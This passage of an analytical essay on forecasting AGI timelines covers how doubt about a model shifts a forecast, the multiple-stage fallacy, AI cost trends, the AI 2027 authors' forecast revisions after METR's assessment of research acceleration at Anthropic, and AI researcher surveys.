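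A forecaster can give a shock like this its own term in the calculation. Halstead's 60% chance of AC by January 2030 assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone who accepts that figure thinks there is a 10% chance of a war over Taiwan before then, and a 25% chance of AC by then if war breaks out. The overall forecast becomes 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 25% = 56.5%. Regional specialists can help estimate the 10%, and the forecaster can get the 25% by rerunning the model with fewer chips. Neither method works for a mistake nobody has thought of. Anyone who already allowed for a war when adjusting the forecast should leave out the extra term, or the war will count twice.

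The separation also helps in judging the model after a missed forecast. If 2030 passes without AC and chip supplies have grown as expected, the forecaster should trust the model less. But if a war has closed the chip factories, the missed date is little evidence against the model. A better test would be whether the model predicts the slower progress when it is given the smaller chip supply.

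## Does doubt about a model make AGI later, sooner or only less certain?

Doubt about a model moves a forecast towards the fallback estimate, which may be higher than the model's for one year and lower for another. The same doubt can therefore make AGI look more likely by an early date and less likely by a later one.

### The median and the tail

Suppose an invented model gives AGI a 50% chance by 2028, 70% by 2030, 90% by 2035 and 98% by 2045. If the model were wrong, its author would give 5%, 10%, 25% and 45% for the same years. With 80% trust in the model, the chance by 2028 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. The table repeats this calculation for other years and levels of trust. The median and the year in which the forecast reaches 90% are estimated by drawing straight lines between the dates.

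| Trust in the model | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Median moves later by | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 98% | – | 2035 |
| 90% | 46% | 64% | 84% | 93% | 6 months | 2042 |
| 80% | 41% | 58% | 77% | 87% | 1 year | after 2045 |
| 50% | 28% | 40% | 58% | 72% | 5 years | after 2045 |

At 80% trust, the median moves only a year later because the model's probability of AGI rises quickly around 2029. If the fallback contributed nothing, the blend would reach 50% when the model reached 50/0.8, or 62.5%, which happens 15 months after the model passes 50%. The fallback adds a few percentage points, which shortens the delay to about a year.

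The 90% date moves much further. A model with 80% of the weight can contribute at most 80 points to the blended forecast, so the fallback must supply the other 10, which it can do only once it reaches 50%. In this example, the fallback is still at 45% in 2045. If it never reached 50%, the blended forecast would never reach 90%. Anyone who gives a model a one in five chance of being wrong, and still names a year by which AGI is 90% likely, must therefore think AGI is at least 50% likely by that year even if the model is wrong.

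Doubt can also make early dates more likely. Suppose another model puts most of its probability around 2040, with a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, 20% by 2035 and 80% by 2045. With 80% trust in that model and the same fallback, these become 2.8%, 21% and 73%. The chance by 2030 almost triples and the chance by 2045 falls, but the median moves by only about half a year, so doubt mostly makes this forecast less certain. The higher chance by 2030 would still matter to a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI by then.

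### A model with few slow cases

Kwa's simple model for METR has a median of late 2032 for automating 99% of AI research, and it gives little probability to much later dates. Kwa looked for input values that would delay the result. Slow automation pushes the median into 2036 only if AI must become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of research to automating 73%. If software improvements get harder to find at nearly the fastest rate in his range, the median is still 2034. He concluded that a date after 2036 would need both, and few runs combine them because the model draws its inputs independently.

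Kwa had simplified a larger model from the AI Futures Project. A member of that project commented that the result seemed "implausibly confident" in 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his all-things-considered view was more uncertain. He had no carefully considered probabilities, and thought he might first need to build other simple models suited to slow progress.

Another commenter objected to how Kwa had narrowed the range. Kwa had dropped time horizons as an input partly because a single parameter can move the forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. The commenter thought that precise models make people overconfident, so it would be wiser to keep such uncertainty in the model. Kwa answered that forecasters shouldn't artificially widen their ranges to match their overall doubts. If a model's range is narrower than its author's own, he said, the model probably leaves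 something out, and the author has to decide whether adding it is worth the effort.

Kwa's approach has the advantage that each range still describes what he believes about that input. But it works only if the forecaster also publishes a number that includes the remaining doubt. Kwa had not, so people who quote "late 2032" are quoting only the model's output.

Kwa also thought there was already evidence against dates as late as 2049. If AI made company engineers 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, then in his model it did 37.5% of the tasks. If it did at most 20% a year earlier, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6, which is at least a 2.4-fold increase in a year. Growing 2.4-fold a year, the ratio would reach 19, or 95% automation, in about four years.

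The member of the AI Futures Project doubted that anyone knew the productivity gain well enough for this, and the arithmetic supports that doubt. Reaching 95% automation would take about eight years with a gain of 1.4x, the bottom of the range Kwa considered plausible, but about 23 years with a gain of 1.3x. People mostly guess at the gain, and a small error in it would be enough to make the late dates plausible again.

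A third commenter extended the model to include bottlenecks, which economists often consider crucial, and found that they delayed the result by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered much more. Kwa agreed about the shape and asked for ideas on how to measure it. Every run of his model uses the same S-shaped curve. If the last research tasks are much harder to automate than the first, every run gives too early a date, and the fallback has to allow for that error.

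### Ten steps to 0.4%

Doubt about a model can raise a forecast substantially when the model's probability is close to zero. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen for AI to perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten probabilities together.

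| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
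| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Problems caused by AI do not delay it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even 3% was unlikely, and that anything above 10% would need unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps. But if a reader gives the framework itself a 10% chance of being wrong, and would put AGI by 2043 at 30% in that case, the forecast becomes 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.4%, more than eight times the original figure. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the 30% fallback. With about a one in three chance that the framework is wrong, the forecast passes 10%, and the ten steps contribute only about 0.3 percentage points of that.

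### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics said that the calculation is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to split an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply them into a tiny one. The standard example comes from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him at best an even chance of surviving each. Trump's win alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But few people would still have given Trump only an even chance in the fourth stage after he had survived the first three.

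Multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine those steps succeeding. For example, in a world where AGI exists, learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour to run, investors would be pouring money into chip factories and power stations. Even a moderate mistake of this sort compounds over ten steps. Ten steps of about 58% each give the 0.4%, while ten of 70% would give 2.8% and ten of 80% would give 11%.

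His second complaint is that people forget there may be other routes to the outcome. AGI that cost far less than $25 an hour would need fewer chips for the same work, so it could spread without as large an expansion of chip production. The third is that people avoid probabilities near 100%. They may give 90% to a step that deserves 99%, and each added step is another chance to make that mistake. The same bias can also make AGI look too likely. Someone could list five things that must all go wrong for AGI *not* to arrive by 2043, give each 60%, and multiply them to get an 8% chance of no AGI.

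Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued at length that they had avoided the fallacy. They agreed that AI progress, running costs and chip production are strongly linked, and said that their 46% for chips already reflected this. Their unconditional forecast for chips would have been much lower. This is a fair answer to the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but it can't show that they revised their beliefs enough.

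One essay on the fallacy offers some evidence that people usually don't. It examines a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which estimated the risk of an AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of several stages, and the figures that reviewers of the report gave for the same stages. Reviewers who gave high figures for one stage tended to give high figures for the others, and 13 of the 15 correlations between stages were positive. The essay warns readers to put almost no trust in this result, partly because the 15 correlations are not independent. If the pattern holds more widely, a person's general attitude to AI affects their estimate for every stage, so a mistaken attitude would push all the estimates the same way. The essay also notes that people often claim that multiplying stages gives low answers, but that good evidence for this is scarce.

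Other critics questioned particular steps. One asked what the 60% for algorithms measured, since its justification drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong, and later steps lowered the probability again for things going wrong. Another noted that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening before 2043, then if they do happen by then, it will probably be just before 2043. That would leave little time for a disaster, yet the last five steps together remove 62% of the remaining probability. The reply was that wars and depressions would strike before AGI arrived and slow its development.

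That answers the question of timing but leaves another gap. A war might delay AGI by three years without preventing it by 2043, yet multiplying by 70% assumes that every such war prevents it. The effect is small, because removing all five disasters from the calculation would raise the result only to 1.1%. The low figure therefore depends mainly on the first five steps, above all on the 16% for cost.

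### The $25 hour

Three years of falling prices have changed the outlook for the cost step. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

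Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the 13-fold figure, finds that the cost of reaching a given score falls by an average of 47% a quarter. The decline slows over time. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, from the Portuguese technology site Pplware, the cost falls by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches the score and by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. The estimates assume that users always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which real customers don't do, and companies may train their models for the tests.

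Answering a benchmark question is very different from doing an hour of somebody's job. Ord came closer to measuring the price of work in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Using METR's data on coding tasks, he divided the cost of running an AI on a task by the time a human would need for it. At the task length where each AI was cheapest per hour, the cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for two of the models to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Some AI therefore already cost well under $25 an hour in 2025.

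Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord cautioned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. He also had few models to compare, so he called the evidence that hourly costs rise with task length moderate.

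If he is right, the first AGI may be far too expensive to replace workers. The forecast for 2043 then depends on how long the price takes to fall. A 14-fold fall, from $350 an hour to $25, would take about a year at 13-fold a year and 20 months at 5-fold. If the first AGI cost $10,000 an hour, the price would have to fall 400-fold, which would take a little over two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. AGI built by the late 2030s could therefore become cheap enough by 2043 even if it started at $10,000 an hour.

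These rates come from tests that AI has already mastered, and nobody has measured them for AI that can do nearly every job. Even so, 16% now looks far too low. Raising it to 80% and leaving the other nine steps unchanged increases the product fivefold, from 0.4% to 2%, which still makes AGI by 2043 very unlikely.

### Obstacles and accelerators

Forecasters who think doubt about a model should push its AGI date later usually give two reasons. A model can't include an obstacle nobody has thought of, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, as Kahneman did with his textbook. This tendency is called the planning fallacy.

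The planning fallacy is a stronger argument against a scenario that lists what a company will do next, which is a kind of plan, than against a forecast that extends a trend. Companies had failed training runs, chip shortages and research ideas that came to nothing while AI's time horizons were growing, so the measured trend already includes those delays. Moving the forecast later to allow for them would count them twice.

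A trend can still meet a new kind of obstacle. Ord thinks that rising spending on each task has driven part of the growth in time horizons and can't continue indefinitely, so useful AI may fall further and further behind the trend. A commenter on Kwa's model worried that models like his leave out the need for data, since testing a new method usually requires examples from real work. Kwa himself described a scenario in which progress stalls because growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, researchers find no new architecture, and companies run out of useful ways to spend more. He was fairly optimistic that companies would keep finding such ways, since they have already found several ways to turn more computation into better AI, and he thought one or two more could keep progress going.

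The case for sooner dates is that forecasting models also leave out developments that speed up progress. Epoch AI reports that its index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. A forecaster who in 2024 considered only the older kind of model would have projected a gain of 12 points over two years, when the actual gain was about 28. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress was a similar mistake, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project's model also turned out to have underestimated progress.

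The most commonly mentioned accelerator is AI speeding up AI research. It is a reason to expect AGI earlier than a model predicts only if the model leaves it out. Davidson's base rate and Cotra's original report left it out, so it is a reason to doubt their later dates. The AI Futures Project's model is built around it, so moving that model's dates earlier for this reason counts it twice. Kwa's model includes it but leaves out research taste, and several of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious, so anyone who doubts the model has specific reasons to expect earlier dates as well as later ones.

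Researchers also disagree about how strong this accelerator would be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models what happens once AI has fully automated AI research, and predicts that software would improve by at least several factors of ten. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that the gain would exceed one factor of ten. Epoch AI has measured that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls about sixfold each year. At that pace, one factor of ten is about 15 months of ordinary progress, and three are nearly four years. Because these gains would begin only after full automation, the dispute matters much more for the date of superintelligence than for the date of AC.

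Forecasters may soon have better evidence of a speed-up. In Epoch AI's tests on simulated data, its index could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

How much the direction matters depends on the probability being adjusted. In the invented model at the start of this section, the chance of AGI by 2028 is 50%. Suppose an overlooked obstacle would lower it to 5% and an overlooked accelerator would raise it to 80%. The obstacle would subtract 45 percentage points and the accelerator would add 30, so doubt would leave the 50% unchanged if accelerators were 1.5 times as likely as obstacles. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether they are.

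The model gives 90% for 2035, so an accelerator can add at most 10 points. If an obstacle would lower the figure to 30%, accelerators would have to be six times as likely as obstacles to cancel it out. Few forecasters would say they are, so doubt lowers the 90% on almost any view of which mistakes are more common. By contrast, obstacles can take at most 0.4 points off the ten-step estimate.

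## How have the AI 2027 authors adjusted their own model, and did it help?

Since publishing the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the AI Futures Project has released both its models' dates and the dates its forecasters believe. Readers can see how far and in which direction each forecaster adjusted the model's dates, and how that adjustment looked after new evidence came in. None of the milestones has arrived, so it isn't yet clear who was right, and assessments so far can only compare older forecasts with newer ones.

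In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The date did not come from a model. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland explains that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing started. The group worked out its timelines forecast late in the project and kept 2027 because setting the story a year later would have meant a lot of rewriting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, had moved to 2028 by publication, though he still thought 2027 the most likely year. The others had later medians. Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, suggested reading it as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile.

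### Lifland's 2030

The model published with the story forecast the superhuman coder (SC), not the Automated Coder (AC). Its two variants had medians in 2027 and December 2028. Lifland's own forecast was 2030. He gave some weight to the possibility that the model was muddled, built on a poor framework or missing something, and some to other methods, which mostly pointed to later dates.

His earlier forecasts give a rough idea of how much weight he gave the model. In December 2024 his median for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts, was 2032. He expected TED-AI about a year after SC, so the model's two variants implied 2028 and 2029. He settled on 2031, which closed one year of the three- or four-year gap and implies a weight of about a quarter to a third. The true weight was probably higher, because early versions of the model had already influenced his 2032 median.

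### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the model's code and write-up and concluded that neither theory nor past data supported it. Much of the critique concerned the variant that extrapolated time horizons, which started from a 15-minute horizon at 80% success and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

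On that second curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings takes less than 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Reaching *n* doublings takes 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Lifland's threshold for SC was a horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. Getting there from 15 minutes requires a little over 16 doublings, which take 37 months before any allowance for AI speeding up research. Getting there from 15 nanoseconds requires 52 doublings, which take just under 45 months. An AI with a time horizon 60 billion times shorter would therefore reach SC only eight months later.

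A Reddit user who made this change in the group's own simulation found that the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still in mid 2026. The 10% mattered much more than the starting point. Halving it to 5% lengthens the wait from 37 months to 51. Yet the group used a single value instead of a range, and titotal thought the arguments for that value were weak.

One of those arguments pointed the wrong way. The group had expected the growth to bend upwards partly because companies now release models sooner after training them. But if an old model was released seven months after training and a new one after only one month, they were trained six months further apart than their release dates suggest, so growth was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

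The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never told anyone to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence. Lifland's forecast of 2030 supports that answer. But by the group's own count, nearly a million people visited the website within weeks, and the scenario they came to has 2027 in its title. titotal declined to offer a rival model, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only make people more overconfident, and recommended plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the response agreed that some hedging against unknown problems was wise but thought a probabilistic model was still better than none.

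### The replacement

By July 2025 Lifland had moved his TED-AI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which the group published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gave the model's representative dates as May 2031 for full coding automation and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki, who had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling, attributed the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips. However, slower growth in chips and staff was only a small part of the group's own explanation.

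The table shows the model's date next to each forecaster's own median, where both are known.

| Update | Forecaster | Milestone | Model output | Own median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | SC | 2027 or December 2028 | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | – | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AC | mid to late 2030 | early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | mid 2036 | January 2035 |
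| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | about 2029 | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | – | mid 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | – | mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | somewhat earlier | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | December 2027 | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | SAR | – | about 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | – | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Both | SAR | February 2027, after filtering | 2027 |

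SAR, the Superhuman AI Researcher, comes after AC and usually before TED-AI, so an earlier date further down the table is a bigger change than it looks. Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some members had assumed this and others had not thought much about it.

In January 2026 Lifland adjusted the model's forecasts, putting AC about a year and a half later and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. This cut the gap between the two milestones from roughly six years to three. He moved TED-AI earlier because the model left out AI's effect on chip research and on the wider economy, both of which would speed up progress after AC.

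The April update then moved both forecasters' medians for AC earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes much of the change to new estimates of how fast time horizons were doubling. Lifland's median estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo's from 5.5 to 4. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both changes were to the model's inputs, so they changed its output as well as the forecasters' own views.

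### Two choices in August

In August 2026, Lifland was glad he had set his first SC forecast later than the model's. He wrote that his 2030 "looks more right" than the model's December 2028. By then his median for AC, which is slightly easier than SC, was January 2030, so his original SC forecast still matched his view.

He pushed his AC forecast later again, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and partly because training data might run short. The adjustment was smaller this time because he considered the new model better tested and less likely to contain simple bugs or conceptual slips. That was a good reason to expect fewer failures like the old model's coding bug, but a weaker reason to trust the equations for how much AI speeds up research, because AI had only just begun to speed it up noticeably and there was little data to test them on.

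Kokotajlo, by contrast, adopted his model's distribution, but made it slightly narrower and moved it one month earlier. He followed the model because its three methods for dating AC agreed. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head.

The agreement between the three methods deserved less confidence if their errors were correlated. Suppose the error in each method's date has a standard deviation of 18 months. The average of the three dates has a standard deviation of about 10 months if the errors are independent, but about 16 months if they have a correlation of 0.7, in which case the second and third methods add little. Correlated errors are likely here, because the three methods share some equations and one person chose all the inputs.

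The extra month came from a fourth method, the group's scoring of *AI 2027*. The group compares how fast the scenario's measurable predictions are coming true with how fast they happen in the story. In April 2026 it estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace. In August it estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which implied AC in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would imply early 2028. This method was hardly independent of the others, because the score includes revenue and the speed-up of software research, which he had already used.

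The average also hid large differences. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that in the group's own scoring, the speed-up AI gives to research was only 17% of the prediction and revenue was at 80%, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. One of the team replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The August update attributed part of the low speed-up score to the group having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. The group's worst miss was public attention to AI, which hardly changed according to a survey. The group also conceded that the Chinese government had not yet consolidated the country's AI projects, which happens by mid 2026 in the story.

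### What METR found inside Anthropic

Three months later, everyone changed their forecast dates because of the estimated speed-up of research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews, and that Anthropic did not pay for it.

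METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

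Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's cautions. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR also warned that it might have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen again recently. It gave little weight to informal votes in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12x.

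Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He defends the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

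Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* says that believing the report takes a good deal of guesswork, and that METR used Anthropic's own index instead of the better-known public one. It also describes an estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

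### The reversal

Lifland and colleagues worked out that METR's figures implied an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old one, and 80% of that is 0.72, which makes 1.72x. The same calculation gives 1.24x at the low end of METR's range and 2.6x at the high end. The group stresses that speeding up all progress by 1.7x is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Progress also needs computing power, which more productive staff do not supply.

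Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November. The group estimated that progress on this measure was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the authors moved their SAR forecasts to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In April, Lifland's median for TED-AI had been about mid-2033.

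To get new dates from the old model, the group kept only the simulated runs in which the AI-driven acceleration in November 2026 matched METR's estimate of 1.7x. The median arrival date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later, because going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower growth than in most of the runs it had kept.

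Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but keeping only the runs near 1.7x treats METR's uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the runs have an acceleration of about 1.2x, 16% have 1.45x and 4% have 1.7x. Suppose also that METR would be one-fifth as likely to reach its estimate if the true figure were 1.2x as if it were 1.7x, and three-fifths as likely if it were 1.45x. Weighting the runs accordingly gives 54% to those at 1.2x, 32% to those at 1.45x and 14% to those at 1.7x. On these numbers, someone who trusted the model should conclude that METR's estimate was probably too high.

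The alternative is to trust METR and doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster had 80% trust in the model. The model gave this acceleration a 4% chance, and the forecaster would have given it 15% if the model were wrong. Seeing the acceleration lowers that trust to (0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.15), or about 52%. The filtered date of February 2027 uses the model's equations but sets aside its probabilities, which makes sense if the equations were right and the inputs too cautious. The group considered both explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

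It also used methods that depend less on the model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capability index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| The share of research tasks Anthropic has automated keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported speed-up keeps growing exponentially | mid 2028 |

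These dates are later than the filtered model's, and most of them leave out any further speed-up from automation. The research taste method is a simplified version of the model, and the others depend heavily on figures from Anthropic, including the staff surveys that METR considered weak. The agreement among these dates is therefore open to the same objection as the agreement Kokotajlo relied on in August.

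The strongest conflicting evidence comes from other companies. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam found that AI's time horizon on real research work is growing slowly. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published any in comparable detail. He and METR could both be right, since METR measured well-specified tasks and he looked at messy ones. But an AI researcher that could replace a company's human researchers would have to handle messy tasks, so his data are a reason to expect SAR later than an extrapolation of AECI suggests.

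### Mowshowitz's objection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought many people were only now making an update they should have made earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, so he thought METR's findings should have been expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Anyone who believed that figure would have found 1.7x only a little surprising. Greenblatt, however, had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

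He also worried that some people had gone too far and now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, went further than the AI Futures Project and warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

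The criticism is fairer to the forecasts people held in October than to the group's August forecasts, because the Opus 5.5 estimate appeared in between. Outsiders in August also lacked the internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, though Anthropic had judged otherwise. Still, the AI Futures Project knew in August that Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in coding, and had reasons to discount it. Lifland and Kokotajlo both doubted staff surveys, but Mowshowitz argues that they and others had discounted the companies' own statements too heavily.

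### Adjusting by instinct

In August, Lifland's first adjustment, from the model's December 2028 to 2030, looked like an improvement. He now expects SAR in 2027. If he is right, SC will have arrived by then too, so the model's date would be at least a year too late and his adjusted date at least two. The adjustment would then have made the forecast worse, and the variant that gave 2027 would have been closest.

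His general reason for pushing dates later was that the model might contain unknown mistakes. It did, and when the group replaced it in December 2025, the dates moved years later. After the next large surprise, they moved years earlier. Two cases are too few to show which direction is more common, but they are evidence against assuming that unknown mistakes always cause delay. That assumption lowers the probability of early dates, whereas doubt about a model whose median is several years away should often raise it. Kokotajlo's extra confidence had a similar drawback, because a narrower distribution leaves less room for surprises in either direction.

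Lifland's more specific adjustment did better. In January he expected TED-AI in January 2035, a year and a half before the model's mid 2036, because he could name factors the model left out that would speed up progress. The November forecast moved much further in that direction, giving a 35–65% chance before 2028, so his date was only slightly closer to it than the model's. A forecaster who names the missing factor can also check later whether it mattered and remove the adjustment once the model includes it, which isn't possible with a year added for unknown problems.

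The forecasters' adjustments moved the model's dates by between one month and about three years. That was less than the later change in Lifland's own TED-AI median, which went from 2031 to 2035 in seven months of 2025, then was back to about 2033 by the following April. Under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter asked the group how volatile its estimates were and whether readers should expect large swings with little warning. The November update was one such swing, and anyone using the group's latest dates should allow for another of similar size in either direction.

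The group's forecast of SAR in 2027 can be tested soon, but the group also wants governments and companies to pause or slow frontier development. The forecast assumes they won't, so if they do, 2027 could end without SAR and without showing whether the group was right.

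## How far should a forecaster move toward what others believe?

In November 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In the latest large survey of published AI researchers, the median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better than humans and 2098 for machines that can do every job. Whatever number a forecaster settles on, many informed people will disagree. Deference means moving that number toward other people's numbers because those people believe them, rather than because of an argument they gave.

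### Two questions, decades apart

AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast for each milestone reaches a 50% probability.

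| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 dates are those of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarizes them. (It gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the first HLMI date.)

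Jobs consist of tasks, so AI that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. Taken literally, the definitions therefore don't allow the date for all jobs to be later than the date for all tasks. Sarma and colleagues say the date for jobs is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the definition of full automation requires only that people could build the machines. Respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, or the word "occupation" may have reminded them of surgeons and judges. According to Portfolio, the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large.

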